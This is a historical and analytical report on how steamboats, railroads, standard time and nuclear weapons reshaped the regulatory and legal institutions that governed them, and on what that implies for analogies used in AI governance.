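# How Past Technologies Transformed the Institutions Meant to Govern Them

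## The premise that earlier hazards left institutions intact

The modern governance of dangerous technology began about two hundred years ago. Steamboat boilers burst, trains collided, and from 1945 a single bomb could destroy a city. Governments responded with inspectors, commissions, licences, secrecy laws and treaties. Historians and political scientists study which of these responses worked and how the new technologies changed the governments that tried to control them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in the subject, since many proposals for governing it borrow from older cases, most of all nuclear weapons.

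One line of reasoning holds that the older cases can teach little about AI. It has four steps:

1. Earlier technologies, such as the steam engine and the atom bomb, created hazards.
2. Institutions that stood outside those technologies managed the hazards, and stayed much the same while they did so.
3. AI alters the institutions themselves, because regulators, courts and armies use it to learn, decide and act.
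4. So the earlier technologies are a poor guide to AI.

The conclusion depends heavily on the second step. If steamboats and bombs also remade the institutions that governed them, AI is not new in that respect, and the old cases may be fairly good guides. The conclusion would then fail even if the third step were true.

Several works on AI governance seem to assume the second step without stating it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences these works stress are that AI is software rather than a physical material, it advances very fast, private firms lead it, inspectors would struggle to monitor it, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risks. The list does not include any effect of AI on the institutions that govern it. Institutions such as the International Atomic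 Energy Agency enter the comparison as models to copy or avoid. However, a reviewer's list is weak evidence of what so many authors believe, and some of the material Hatz covers fits the premise badly. For example, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue from the early nuclear years that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside organisations, which is an effect on the institution itself.

*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* assigns the same roles. It looks for institutional responses that work across several technologies and calls for standing international frameworks, so that governments need not start afresh each time. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, comes nearer to stating the premise. He argues that no past transition was a true singularity, a break that makes existing laws and tools of governance useless, because disruptive shifts "eventually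 became governable through new norms and institutions". In the nuclear case, he writes, ordinary life went on under deterrence and treaties. But if the institutions were new, something in the old arrangement had not stayed intact. Makrehchi treats the new institutions as the remedy for the disruption, though they could equally be counted as part of it.

Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, likewise describes governance as institutions adapting to externalities, meaning costs that an activity puts on people outside it. Yet Dafoe also writes that the technology of the past two centuries was on balance good for labour and for liberal institutions, though this arguably depended on how far both were useful economic and military complements to it. If that is right, liberal institutions owed part of their strength to the technology of their day and were never independent of it.

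This assumption may have had so little scrutiny partly because of a gap in research. Lindvall (2017), in *Technology and Politics*, found that the *American Political Science Review*, the field's leading journal, had published three articles with "technology" or a variant of it in the title in more than a hundred years. The count is crude, since a study of the telegraph need not use the word, but his wider survey found a similar gap. Scholars of comparative politics had studied how new media change voters and protesters, but hardly how machines change the administration. Scholars of science and technology had mostly studied what states do about technology. The exceptions he found were historical studies of single countries.

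### What counts as a transformation

An institution is a lasting set of rules, offices and expectations that determines who may decide what. An organisation is a single body that works within an institution, as a particular police force does within criminal justice. A risk institution is one that detects, limits or responds to large-scale harm, such as a safety regulator, an inspectorate or a nuclear command.

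Whether such an institution "stayed much the same" depends on what counts as change. Under a loose definition, almost any new law would count. Transformation is a stricter standard that requires a lasting change in at least one of the institution's legal powers, who makes its decisions, what it can know, or whom it depends on, so an institution that takes on a new task but does it in the old way has not been transformed.

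Suppose a town council licenses restaurants, and a committee of councillors hears each application. If the council begins to license market stalls with the same form and the same committee, it has more work, but nothing else changes. If a new law lets the council close a dirty kitchen on the spot, its powers have changed. If the choice to close a kitchen passes from the councillors to a salaried inspector, someone else decides. If doctors must report every case of food poisoning, the council can know things it could not know before. If the council replaces its own inspectors with ones the restaurants pay, it has come to depend on the trade it oversees. No machine causes any of these changes, so a similar change that coincides with the arrival of a new machine may have another cause.

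The four marks can change separately, and even in opposite directions. For example, an inspectorate may gain formal powers while becoming dependent on the industry for its facts. Some changes are also easier to document than others. A change in powers is usually recorded in a dated statute, but dependence tends to grow without anyone voting for it, so historians have to reconstruct it from budgets, contracts and careers.

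### Testing whether the technology was the cause

An institutional change that follows a new technology may owe more to a war, a political movement or the growth of cities. Three checks help to separate the technology's effect from these other causes. The first is whether the technology was in use before the change, with a plausible gap between them. The second is whether some countries had the technology but did not make the change. The third is whether the same change happened in places or periods that did not yet have the technology.

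Schools are one example. Lindvall and his co-author Ben Ansell noticed that European conflicts over whether central government should run the schools began only in the second half of the nineteenth century. They suggest that before railways and the telegraph, no national government could have run a school system directly. Both technologies greatly extended governments' reach. The journey from Vienna to Trieste, the Austro-Hungarian empire's main port about 500 kilometres away, took at least five days by stagecoach, but one day by train once the line was complete in 1857. A message took two days by courier, and hours or minutes by telegraph.

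The dates partly fit the view that railways and telegraphy led to centralised schooling. On Lindvall's chronology, Britain had an inter-city railway in the 1830s and commercial telegraphy began in the 1840s, but no Western European government attempted a centralised school system until the 1870s, and the first to do so was a liberal government in Belgium, not Britain. The technology seems to have made central control possible, but it does not explain why Belgian liberals wanted it.

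A 1933 dispute illustrates the other two checks. During a United States Senate debate about arms embargoes, supporters of international organisation claimed that modern communications caused local wars to spread. *Invention, Interdependence, and the Lag*, a history of such ideas in Britain and the United States between 1910 and 1950, recounts the reply of John Bassett Moore, an authority on international law and a former judge of the international court. Moore pointed out that the First World War had not begun as a local war and had not spread further than every war before it. Wide wars therefore predated their supposed cause. Many later wars had stayed local despite the telegraph and the radio. He added that faster communications also had an opposing effect, since they strengthened the state and would help the United States enforce its neutrality.

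Moore's examples are good evidence against the claims that communications always spread wars or that nothing else does. They are weaker evidence against the claim he meant to dismiss, that communications make wars more likely to spread. To rule that out, he would have had to compare how often wars spread before and after communications changed. The same limit applies to institutions. One country with railroads and no railroad commission shows that railroads don't compel a government to create one, but they could still make it more likely.

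Politics can also shape technology. Lindvall separates general technologies, which people often develop for commercial reasons, from the particular tools that states make out of them. General technologies can sometimes be treated as outside shocks to politics, but a state's own tools never can, because politics produced them. By this reasoning, a commercial railroad is a better test of technology's effect on politics than the atom bomb, which governments ordered, paid for and built. The nuclear case is also weaker evidence because it happened only once and nobody can observe how the 1940s would have gone without the bomb, a point Hatz records from the works under review.

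New machines and government reforms may also share a cause. *Technological Change and the International System* examined how states took up new technologies over two hundred years and found that they did so faster when international power was less concentrated in a few states. Governments that fear their rivals adopt new machines, and they may well reorganise their ministries for the same reason. In that case, an observer who looks only at the machine and the ministry will wrongly conclude that one changed the other. The economist John Hicks, whom Lindvall cites, traced an "Administrative Revolution" in government to the experience of managing the First World War. Offices had telephones and typewriters by then, but the war could also explain the change.

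### Three views of which comes first

Scholars have held at least three general views about the direction of influence between technology and institutions. One is cultural lag, the delay between a change in technology and the adjustment of the customs, laws and organisations around it. Its leading theorist was the American sociologist William F. Ogburn, who published the idea in *Social Change* in 1922 and later wrote that he had been using the term since 1914. *Invention, Interdependence, and the Lag* documents how often writers on world affairs made similar arguments. They reasoned that steamships, telegraphs and aircraft had tied nations together, but diplomats and national governments had not caught up. They believed this mismatch led to war and that new international bodies would correct it.

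Of the three views, this one is closest to the premise because it treats institutions as separate from machines and slower to change. But it does not support the idea that institutions stay the same, since a lag ends when the institution changes.

Cultural lag is hard to judge because calling a government late requires knowing where it ought to be, and people who agreed that there was a lag had very different views about that. Raymond Fosdick, who lectured on the subject in the 1920s, wanted the League of Nations and a more scientific study of society. H. G. Wells, in a best-selling novel of 1933, put the world under a small group of aviators. Emery Reves argued in 1945 for a world federation and thought the new United Nations was inadequate because it left national sovereignty intact. Not every institution had been slow, either. The Telegraphic Union and the Universal Postal Union already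 existed when the political scientist Paul Reinsch cited them in 1911 as proof that international government was growing out of practical need.

Technological determinism is the stronger thesis that technology develops by a logic of its own and political forms follow from it. In its strongest form, it implies that countries with the same machines end up with much the same institutions. Lindvall cites milder arguments that put technology first. The historian Samuel Finer held that the modern state of the nineteenth century was possible only because of the technologies of the Industrial Revolution. The sociologist Michael Mann traced the state's growing reach into society at least indirectly to better roads, ships and telegraphs, along with mass literacy. In both accounts, technology makes political change possible but does not explain who takes advantage of it. Hicks unintentionally showed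 how much that leaves out. He wrote in 1969 that it would be technically easier to govern New Zealand from London than it had been to govern Scotland from London in the eighteenth century. That was no doubt true, but London had by then given up governing New Zealand.

Lindvall's own explanation is that a government's decision to adopt a technology is a political choice. Rulers who expect a new technology to help their opponents have a reason not to adopt it, however efficient it is.

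The third view is co-production, a term that Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, made prominent with the collection *States of Knowledge* (2004). It holds that people develop their knowledge and technology together with their political order, and that each shapes the other as it forms. The census is an example. A state that wants to collect income taxes and provide social benefits needs good records of its population, so it has a reason to invest in counting and filing. Better records then make further taxes and benefits feasible, and officials come to see the population through the categories on the form. The filing system and the welfare state therefore develop together.

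Co-production is probably the most accurate description of the three, but it is also the hardest to test, because almost any sequence of events fits an account in which everything shapes everything else. Historians can address this by breaking a long history into dated steps and examining each one separately. If a legislature creates a commission decades after the first accidents, that looks like lag. If countries with very different politics all adopt the same arrangement soon after the machine arrives, that is some evidence for determinism. If officials chose the machine's design to suit their own office, the institution shaped the technology.

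### Sceptics of transformation, and Herrera's reply

The political scientist Eugene Skolnikoff doubts that technology has transformed the international order. In *The Elusive Transformation* (1993), he surveyed security, trade, the environment and the spread of weapons, and described a "dramatic evolution" of world politics in the twentieth century as science and technology interacted with international affairs. In *Will Science and Technology Undermine the International Political System?* (2002), he concluded that the system's fundamental principles and organisation had remained substantially the same, even though the actors and issues had changed. He judged science and technology to be no more subversive of that system than other pressures for change. His main example is climate change, where economic, political and social considerations dominate policy, although one might expect scientific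 ones to.

Past predictions give this some support. In 1929, the political scientist Pitman Potter forecast that another seventy years would completely unify world markets and information and bring something close to a world state. By 1999, communications had improved far beyond anything he could have known, but no world state had emerged.

Skolnikoff's conclusion supports the premise less than it may seem to, because it concerns the state system as a whole. Sovereign states can remain the basic units of world politics while decisions inside them pass from one office to another. Even at the international level, he grants that the actors changed, which may well mean that who decides changed too. The climate example is evidence against determinism, since governments did not let the science settle the matter, but it has little bearing on what happens to a ministry or a command that does its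 daily work through a new machine.

In *Technology and international transformation*, Herrera (2006) argues for transformation, using the railroad and the atom bomb as his cases. One chapter links early industrialisation to the industrialisation of war, and another pairs the bomb with what he calls the scientific state. His thesis is that international politics shapes and even defines technologies. This challenges the second step of the premise, which assumes that institutions and hazards are separate. If states and their rivalries helped to shape the railroad and the bomb, the institutions were involved before there was any hazard to manage. The argument does not by itself establish that a given agency or command changed in any of the four respects, since an institution can build a machine without changing.

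A defender of the premise could accept most of this and still argue that, although agencies came and went and some changed a good deal, the legislatures, courts and electorates that created and corrected them stayed in place. This narrower claim is more plausible than the original, but it has to be checked case by case. A legislature that sets up a railroad commission can abolish it at the next session, but no legislature has time to meet when a missile arrives within half an hour.

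## Technology as the thing governed and as the means of governing

A technology is an object of governance when people make rules about it, as when a city bans electric scooters from the pavement. It is a medium of governance when a governing body uses it to learn, decide or enforce, as when the city uses satellite positioning to find the scooters and fine their riders. One technology can be both. People who argue that AI is new treat the steam engine and the atom bomb as hazards to be governed, but AI as a tool of government. Comparing the older technologies as objects with AI as a medium makes AI look newer than it is, because it leaves out whatever the older technologies did as media.

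Governing has three steps. Detecting means finding out what people are doing or what condition a thing is in. Deciding means settling what should follow, both in general rules and in single cases. Enforcing means carrying out the decision, for example through a fine, an arrest or a locked gate. A new device may change one step without changing the others. Better binoculars help a coastguard detect smugglers, but they don't change who decides whether to prosecute.

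### How a device can take over a step

In *The Tools of Government* (1983), the British political scientist Christopher Hood set out a widely used list of four resources that governments work with: nodality (a position at the centre of an information network), authority, treasure and organisation. A government can use each of them to gather information or to act on people. It can use money, for instance, to pay an informer or subsidise a safer boiler. Hood was interested in the point where government meets the public, so his scheme covers detection and enforcement well but includes little about the decisions made in between. That is a serious gap for this report, since software now makes some of those decisions.

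The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig popularised the phrase "code is law" in the late 1990s. He meant that the design of a computer system determines what its users can do, much as a statute determines what they may do. Liu, Maas and colleagues recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* that he identified four forces that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which includes code. In one of his examples, telephone companies' move to digital networks made wiretapping harder for the police, so the United States government passed a law requiring the companies to choose network designs that allowed it. The law regulated the telephone network, which the police would in turn use to detect crime.

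Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, went further with the idea of technological management, which means designing people's surroundings so that an unwanted act is no longer possible. He imagined three types of regulator. One relies on rules alone, another uses design to encourage people to follow the rules, and the last builds compliance into the environment. Speeding shows how the steps pass from people to devices along the way:

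| Arrangement | Detects | Decides | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit and patrol | Officer | Officer, then a court if the driver objects | Officer or court |
| Camera with human review | Camera | Clerk, then a court if the driver objects | Clerk, by sending a fine |
| Camera with automatic fines | Camera | Software, then a court if the driver objects | Software, by sending a fine |
| Speed limiter in the car | Limiter | Whoever set the limiter, in advance | Limiter |

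The patrol officer can use discretion and wave on a driver who is rushing an injured child to hospital. With the limiter, that driver cannot break the rule and explain it to a judge afterwards. If Brownsword's model is right, both the reach of law and the legal procedures that check power will shrink as regulators rely more on such devices. Liu and colleagues also report a warning that perfect automated enforcement would make many laws much harsher, because legislators drafted them on the unstated assumption that officials would enforce them leniently and miss some offences.

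### Railway time becomes public law

In the early 1880s, North American railroads ran on roughly fifty different times, often the local time of a company's headquarters or of a large city on its line. Most towns kept their own time by the sun. This was awkward for passengers and dangerous for trains. On a single track, the timetable set which train had the right to the line, and crews used their watches to tell whether another train was due. This kept trains apart only if both crews had their watches set to the same time.

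William F. Allen, the secretary of the railroads' time convention, drew up a plan for time zones one hour apart, and the railroads adopted it on 18 November 1883, though no statute required them to. Many cities soon set their public clocks to railroad time, but others refused, and courts had to decide which noon or midnight a law or contract meant. In 1889 the Supreme Court of Georgia held that state law recognised only solar time, and that people in one line of business could not replace it with a standard of their own.

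Congress adopted standard time for the District of Columbia in 1884 but did not extend it to the rest of the country until the Standard Time Act of March 1918. The Act applied zone time to interstate trains and to deadlines in federal law, and it required the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, to draw the zone boundaries. The Commission had to consider the convenience of commerce and the railroads' existing junctions and division points, so the companies' operating map became part of public law.

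Until 1918, standard time was mainly a means for private companies to govern their trains. After that, the federal government also regulated standard time and used it for its own deadlines. Judged by powers, deciders, knowledge and dependence, this was a small transformation, because the commission gained a power and a public body now had the final say over boundaries that the companies had drawn for themselves.

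The railroads explain why anyone wanted uniform time and why the zones looked as they did, but not why Congress acted in 1918. The 1918 Act also introduced daylight saving, largely to save fuel during the war. Congress repealed daylight saving in 1919 but kept the zones, so the war probably affected when the law passed but was not the only reason for it. In Britain, the railways had largely adopted Greenwich time by about 1850, and Parliament made it the legal time of Great Britain in 1880, without the pressure of a world war. The gap of about thirty years in both countries is some evidence that railways tended to lead to such laws, although two cases cannot establish it.

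### A camera, a seal and a bomb

The two roles are easy to tell apart in the case of standard time because they belong to different periods. In other cases they overlap. Police use speed cameras to detect traffic offences, but the cameras are themselves subject to rules about accuracy and placement, and a driver who contests a fine may well rely on those rules. A speed camera can therefore be a means of governing or a thing governed, depending on the rule in question.

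A numbered seal on a shipping container does much less. It shows whether someone has opened the door, but only if an inspector later checks the number, and it won't stop a thief with bolt cutters. The seal therefore serves only to detect. Customs authorities may set standards for seals, which makes seals objects of governance too, but only because they are used as a means of governing, since a seal on its own endangers nobody.

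A nuclear weapon that a state keeps to deter attack is the hardest of these cases to classify. It affects how rivals behave, but a medium of enforcement also needs a rule or decision to enforce. If any threat between states counted, every army would be a medium of governance, and the term would no longer be useful. The label fits better where an alliance treaty commits its members to answer an attack on any one of them, because the weapon then backs a rule they have agreed on. Even then, it is an unusual means of enforcement because it succeeds only as long as nobody has to fire it. The state that owns the weapon also governs it, through strict rules about who may order its use.

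### When one technology fills both roles

A technology that is both governed and used to govern can weaken the body that is supposed to oversee it. Suppose an office must approve speed cameras before the police can buy them, and one camera model in a hundred has a faulty chip that makes it read speeds 10 per cent too low. If the office tests the cameras with independent equipment that misses 5 per cent of such faults, it will approve one model in 2,000 with the fault. If it instead tests each model against a reference device built on the same chip, both devices will read low by the same amount and the faulty model will always pass. The office will then approve one model in a hundred with the fault, twenty times as many, even though its staff and legal powers haven't changed.

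The police may then see low speeds on their screens, conclude that the roads are safe and withdraw the patrols, whose officers might have noticed that traffic was moving faster than the cameras showed. With fewer independent observations, the next fault is harder to find, so the damage can compound. AI that assesses other AI is open to the same problem. An independent check stops this cycle, and for the speed cameras, an officer with a stopwatch and a measured stretch of road would be enough.

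### How technology develops, displaces or destroys law

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has given the fullest account of how a technology can change the law that governs it. His *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019) distinguishes three effects of AI on international law. In legal development, states patch the law with new or clearer rules. In displacement, technology takes over work that law used to do. In destruction, the law erodes because states cannot repair the gaps or no longer see much reason to comply. Maas thought development could in principle deal with many of the problems, and that a shift to an "automated international law" was unlikely. In practice, however, he expected AI to be destructive to key areas of international law, because the gaps would be hard to patch and powerful states would gain military and strategic options that made treaties less attractive.

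*AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (Maas, 2021) divides displacement into three routes that roughly match the three steps of governing. Machines might help to create rules and arbitrate disputes (deciding), or they might monitor and enforce compliance (detecting and enforcing). Designed environments might also control behaviour in place of legal rules, as in Brownsword's technological management.

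Maas, John Danaher and four co-authors turned the triad into a general model of legal disruption, which they built for AI but expected to work for other technologies. The first of its two stages is a "disruptive moment", when people see that the existing law no longer fits what a technology allows them to do. This moment can come long after the invention. A new device may make an action possible years before anyone thinks of it, or people may think of it but hold back on moral grounds. A long gap between a machine's invention and a new law therefore does not show that the machine was irrelevant, since the disruptive use may have been recent.

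In the later stage, lawmakers respond with development, displacement or destruction, or fail to respond. Liu and colleagues separate four reasons for development: the law has a gap, its application is uncertain, its scope is wrong, or it is obsolete. Submarines, for example, made early treaties on naval war obsolete. The treaties forbade attacks on civilian ships without warning and obliged the attacker to rescue survivors. These rules assumed that the attacker was a surface ship with room for survivors, which a submarine lacks, so the treaties became ineffective although no one had repealed them. The model also treats erosion as a form of destruction, and cyberweapons are its main example. Many people agree that such weapons need rules, but it is hard to identify attackers or monitor compliance, and political deadlock has prevented a global treaty.

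The responses can occur together. Drones create a need for new law on privacy, liability and no-fly zones (development), give police a new way to watch people (displacement), and help gangs smuggle drugs past the usual controls (destruction). In the terms used here, the drone is an object of governance in the new rules, a medium of governance for the police, and a means of evasion for the gangs.

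The model also distinguishes disruption by where it starts. Disruption is extrinsic when people adopt a technology for reasons unrelated to law, as carmakers do with self-driving cars, and the law has to adjust. It is intrinsic when the legal system encourages the technology. A police force may adopt facial recognition to enforce the criminal law better, but the technology's effects on people's behaviour and on other legal norms may then undermine the criminal law. Intrinsic disruption starts with a technology used as a medium of governing, and it can happen even when the technology works properly.

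Liu and colleagues name the railway as a subject for future work, and standard time fits their model fairly well. The disruption was extrinsic, since the railway companies acted for their own reasons. The court cases about noon and midnight were examples of legal uncertainty, and the Act of 1918 was legal development. But the model is limited because it classifies what happens to law, which is only part of what happens to institutions. A court that applies a new rule in the old way has taken part in legal development without being transformed. Displacement is much more likely to transform an institution, because it usually changes who makes the decisions or whom the institution depends on.

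The paper acknowledges that its model does not show which conditions lead to which response, so the model can describe a past case but not predict the next one. *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) finds a related weakness in Maas's later and longer treatment. Maas diagnoses disruption clearly, but he deals only in passing with who gains and who loses from each reform, and says little about why those who profit from opacity or speed would accept restraints. Many developers and users of a disruptive technology lack the strong reason to coordinate that the railroad companies had in 1883.

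### The objection that every technology is both

One could easily argue that the distinction does not sort technologies into separate groups, because governments both regulate and use almost every important one. They regulated steamboats, for example, and also sent mail, troops and officials on them. Roxana Vatanparast's doctoral thesis on technology and international law disputes accounts that treat digital technologies and data as objects of governance and not as sources of it. It argues that international legal regimes helped to build the physical infrastructure beneath these technologies, and that the infrastructure helped to shape the regimes in return. If so, the distinction between object and means may separate two parts of a single process.

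The same technology can be both governed and used to govern, but these are still different roles, just as a doctor can also be a patient. A technology has the second role when a governing body relies on it for a particular step, and bodies vary greatly in how well they could manage without it. An inspector who loses every seal can still count the goods, while a road authority that has replaced its patrols with speed limiters may have no other way to enforce the limit.

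Reliance comes in degrees, so some cases will be borderline. A rough test that can settle many of them is whether a fault in the technology would change what the body learns, decides or can enforce. A steamboat inspector who travelled to work by steamboat would arrive late if its boiler failed, but he could still test another vessel's boiler with a hand pump and a pressure gauge, and the reading would be the same.

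## Steamboats, railroads and the regulatory agency

In 1852 Congress put steamboats under a board of expert inspectors, thirty-five years before it created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads. American legal historians conventionally date the modern regulatory agency to the Commission. On that account, the railroads gave rise to a form of government body that the United States later used for trade, broadcasting and nuclear power. *Federal Administration and Administrative Law in the Gilded Age* (Mashaw, 2010) calls the account partial at best, and the steamboat board is among its best evidence.

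### Boiler explosions and the law of 1838

Steamboats spread along American rivers from the 1810s, and their boilers often burst. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Engineers could only guess at the cause. One popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. In the early 1830s the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Its committee blew up test boilers in a quarry, disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst violently without any sudden rise in pressure. In 1836 the committee offered Congress a draft law with standards for boiler metal, plate thickness and pressure tests.

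Congress acted only in 1838, after the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and it left out nearly all of the Institute's technical advice. Under the Act, as *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) describes it, a boat's owner or master asked a federal district judge to appoint a competent inspector. The inspector examined the hull once a year and the boilers every six months, and the owner paid him five dollars each time. The Act defined a sound boiler only as one "fit for use" and otherwise relied on the courts. An owner without a certificate faced a $500 fine, a negligent captain or engineer could stand trial for manslaughter, and a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence unless the defendant could rebut it.

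Ten years later the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, told the Senate why the law had failed. The judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the inspectors they appointed. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and boilers, so a captain could pick the inspector who knew least about whatever was wrong with his boat. Boats also passed through many districts, so captains could look for the most lenient inspector, and inspectors competing for the same fees had little reason to detect faults. The criminal penalties were no more effective. Prosecutors brought eighteen cases in the first decade and won nine, and six of the nine people convicted had all or part of their penalty remitted. Juries were unwilling to convict a man of manslaughter for simple carelessness.

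### A board that licensed, made rules and judged cases

The Act of August 1852 replaced this system with a permanent service. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors with the Senate's consent. Each ran a district, and together they formed a board that met at least once a year. Below them, local inspectors of hulls and of boilers received a fixed salary, while the owners' fees went to the Treasury. The inspectors tested boilers by pumping in water at one and a half times the permitted working pressure. Water under pressure reveals a weak plate but does far less damage than steam if the plate fails.

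Early in 1853, two steamers, the Fall City and the Pittsburgh, collided in fog on the Ohio. The board had already ordered pilots to ring the bell and blow the whistle at least every two minutes in fog. The local inspectors at Cincinnati took sworn evidence, found that the crews had tried to avoid the collision but had not kept up the signals, and suspended the pilots' licences. They kept the suspensions short because the rule was new. The new service had itself made the rule, licensed the pilots, investigated the accident and imposed the penalty. Local inspectors had to give written reasons when they revoked a licence, and the holder could appeal to the supervising inspector. Mashaw found no earlier federal statute that required written reasons for an administrative decision.

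This transformed steamboat regulation. The government could now refuse a licence before anyone was hurt, whereas the 1838 Act had relied mostly on punishment afterwards. Salaried officials now made decisions that had been left to judges, juries and inspectors chosen by the boats' owners. The government also learned more, because licensed pilots and engineers had to report defects and the board compiled accident figures from every district.

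It is less clear how far the inspectors' dependence on the steamboat trade changed. Salaries freed them from the owners' fees, but most people who knew enough to inspect a steamboat had learned in the trade. Licensing also gave the trade a new reason to organise. An association of engineers asked the board to base its licences on examinations by engineers' own societies, but the board refused. The pilots seem to have had more success. Mark Twain, a former pilot, recalled that a new applicant needed the signatures of two licensed pilots. Once every licensed pilot on the river belonged to the pilots' association, the association could decide who entered the profession.

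The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that the explosions persuaded Americans that the federal government was allowed to control private industry as well as help it. Mashaw disputes this. He checked a Treasury report that Burke had cited as evidence that steamboat owners denied the government's right to interfere, and found that it recorded their refusal to cooperate but no such denial. Congress heard almost no constitutional objections when it passed the Acts of 1838 and 1852, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1824 that the federal power over commerce included navigation. If Mashaw is right, the explosions gave Congress a reason to use a power it already had, and the novelty was the board.

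### Whether the board made steamboats safer

In 1857 the Treasury reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the 1852 Act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. But the earlier count came from newspapers, and later newspaper counts were nearly twice as high as those of the inspectors who investigated the accidents. Halving the earlier count to correct for this gives about 790 deaths, still two and a half times the later figure.

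Raw counts also do not account for the growth of traffic. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) estimated the total distance passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year, and divided the number of explosions by it. Averaging their yearly rates gives about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 8 in 1848–52 and 2 in 1853–60. The rate had therefore fallen by more than 80 per cent before the new inspectors began work.

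To separate the law from this trend, the three economists modelled the explosion rate using the passage of time, the average age of the boats, how heavily people crowded them, and whether the 1852 Act was in force. The Act's coefficient was −1.05 on the logarithm of the rate. This implies a rate about 65 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, since e^−1.05 is about 0.35. The 1838 Act had no measurable effect. They also projected the trend from before 1852 forward, to estimate what would have happened without the new law:

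| Year | Actual explosions per billion person-miles | Projected without the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| 1856 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 1860 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

The gap narrowed because the projected rate kept falling while the actual rate did not. The Act may mainly have brought forward an improvement that boilermakers would have achieved some years later. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and the study is an unpublished first draft. Several safety devices also came into wide use just before 1852. One was the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boilers while the boat was stopped at a dock, where most explosions happened. Langlois and colleagues reran the model as if the law had taken effect in 1848 or 1850 and found no significant drop. This makes it less likely that the devices alone explain the fall.

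*Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, credits the two Acts together with a dramatic fall in explosions and deaths. The econometric results support the narrower claim that only the second Act worked. Mashaw attributes the difference to the permanent inspectors and their power to make rules, while Langlois and colleagues stress the pressure tests. These explanations are hard to separate because the tests needed inspectors whom the owners had not chosen.

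The hazard from steamboat boilers was declining when Congress created the board, so the hazard alone does not explain the board's creation. Langlois and colleagues estimate that the risk of dying in a boiler explosion, per mile traveled, was of roughly the same order as the risk of dying in a car for most of the twentieth century. Boilers also burst in factories and locomotives, but one explosion on a crowded boat could kill a hundred people within sight of a city. Steamboats concentrated the deaths in a few terrible events, and Congress responded to those events.

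### From boiler explosions to freight rates

Railroads led to regulation mainly because of their prices. A railroad is expensive to build, but carrying one more load of grain costs comparatively little. Where two lines competed, each could cut its rates almost to the cost of running the train. It then had to recover the cost of the track from customers who had no other line. A farmer in a town with one railroad could therefore pay more than a competitor whose grain travelled further.

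State governments responded first. Massachusetts set up a commission in 1869 that could investigate railroads and publish its findings but not set rates. Illinois and several other Midwestern states, under pressure from farmers and merchants, went further in the early 1870s and fixed maximum charges, some by statute and some through commissions. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois limit on what Chicago grain warehouses could charge, reasoning that the public had an interest in such businesses. It upheld state limits on railroad rates in companion cases the same day.

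Nine years later the Court took much of this power away. The Wabash railroad had charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry freight from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, but 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles nearer to New York. Illinois law prohibited charging more for the shorter trip. In *Wabash v. Illinois* (1886), the Court held that a state could not regulate the price of a journey that crossed its borders, even for the part inside the state. Only Congress could do that, and it had not yet done so, so the decision left most long-distance freight without a regulator.

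Congress had been debating the question for more than a decade. In 1874 a Senate committee had concluded that Congress could regulate interstate railroads, citing the steamboat Acts as evidence. By the mid-1880s there were two rival plans. John Reagan, a Texas Democrat in the House, wanted a list of prohibited practices that shippers could enforce in the ordinary courts. Senator Shelby Cullom, an Illinois Republican, wanted a commission. The Interstate Commerce Act of February 1887 combined the two. It required reasonable and published rates, prohibited railroads from pooling their traffic or revenue, and restricted charging more for a shorter journey than for a longer one. It also created a commission of five members with staggered terms, no more than three from one party. The president could remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

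The new commission was weaker than the steamboat board. It could order a railroad to stop a practice, but if the railroad refused, the commission had to ask a federal court to enforce the order, and the judges could reconsider the evidence from scratch. In 1896 the Supreme Court remarked that the Act gave the commission no power to set rates, and in 1897 it ruled so directly. The commission could declare a rate unreasonable but could not set a replacement. Later in 1897 the Court held that competition could justify a higher charge for a shorter journey, which left the restriction on such charges with little force.

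The Hepburn Act of 1906 allowed the commission to set maximum rates after a complaint and a hearing. Its orders took effect unless a court suspended them, so the railroad, rather than the commission, now had to sue. The act also allowed the commission to prescribe how railroads kept their accounts, which it could then use to check their claims about costs.

Between 1897 and 1906, the Interstate Commerce Commission went from mostly hearing complaints to setting rates. Trains changed little in those years, so the technology cannot explain the shift. Judges had read the first statute narrowly, and President Theodore Roosevelt and a reforming Congress then wrote a broader one. The railroads explain why people wanted rates controlled, and the demand reached Washington because rail lines crossed state borders. Politics and law determined how much power the commission had and whether judges could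 overrule it.

### The first agency or the most copied one

Mashaw describes the steamboat board as combining features lawyers usually associate with much later agencies. It had several members, dealt with one industry, issued licences and judged cases, like the commissions of the twentieth century, and it made detailed technical rules, as later safety regulators did. He also finds administrative law in fields where no new machine was involved. From its first years, he notes, the federal government collected taxes, paid military pensions and sold public land, and officials developed their own rules for deciding such cases. Customs officials, for example, had heard appeals for decades before 1852.

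Federal agencies made rules and judged cases before the railroads had a federal regulator, and some did so in fields that involved neither steamboats nor railroads. Railroads were therefore not necessary for the basic form of the regulatory agency.

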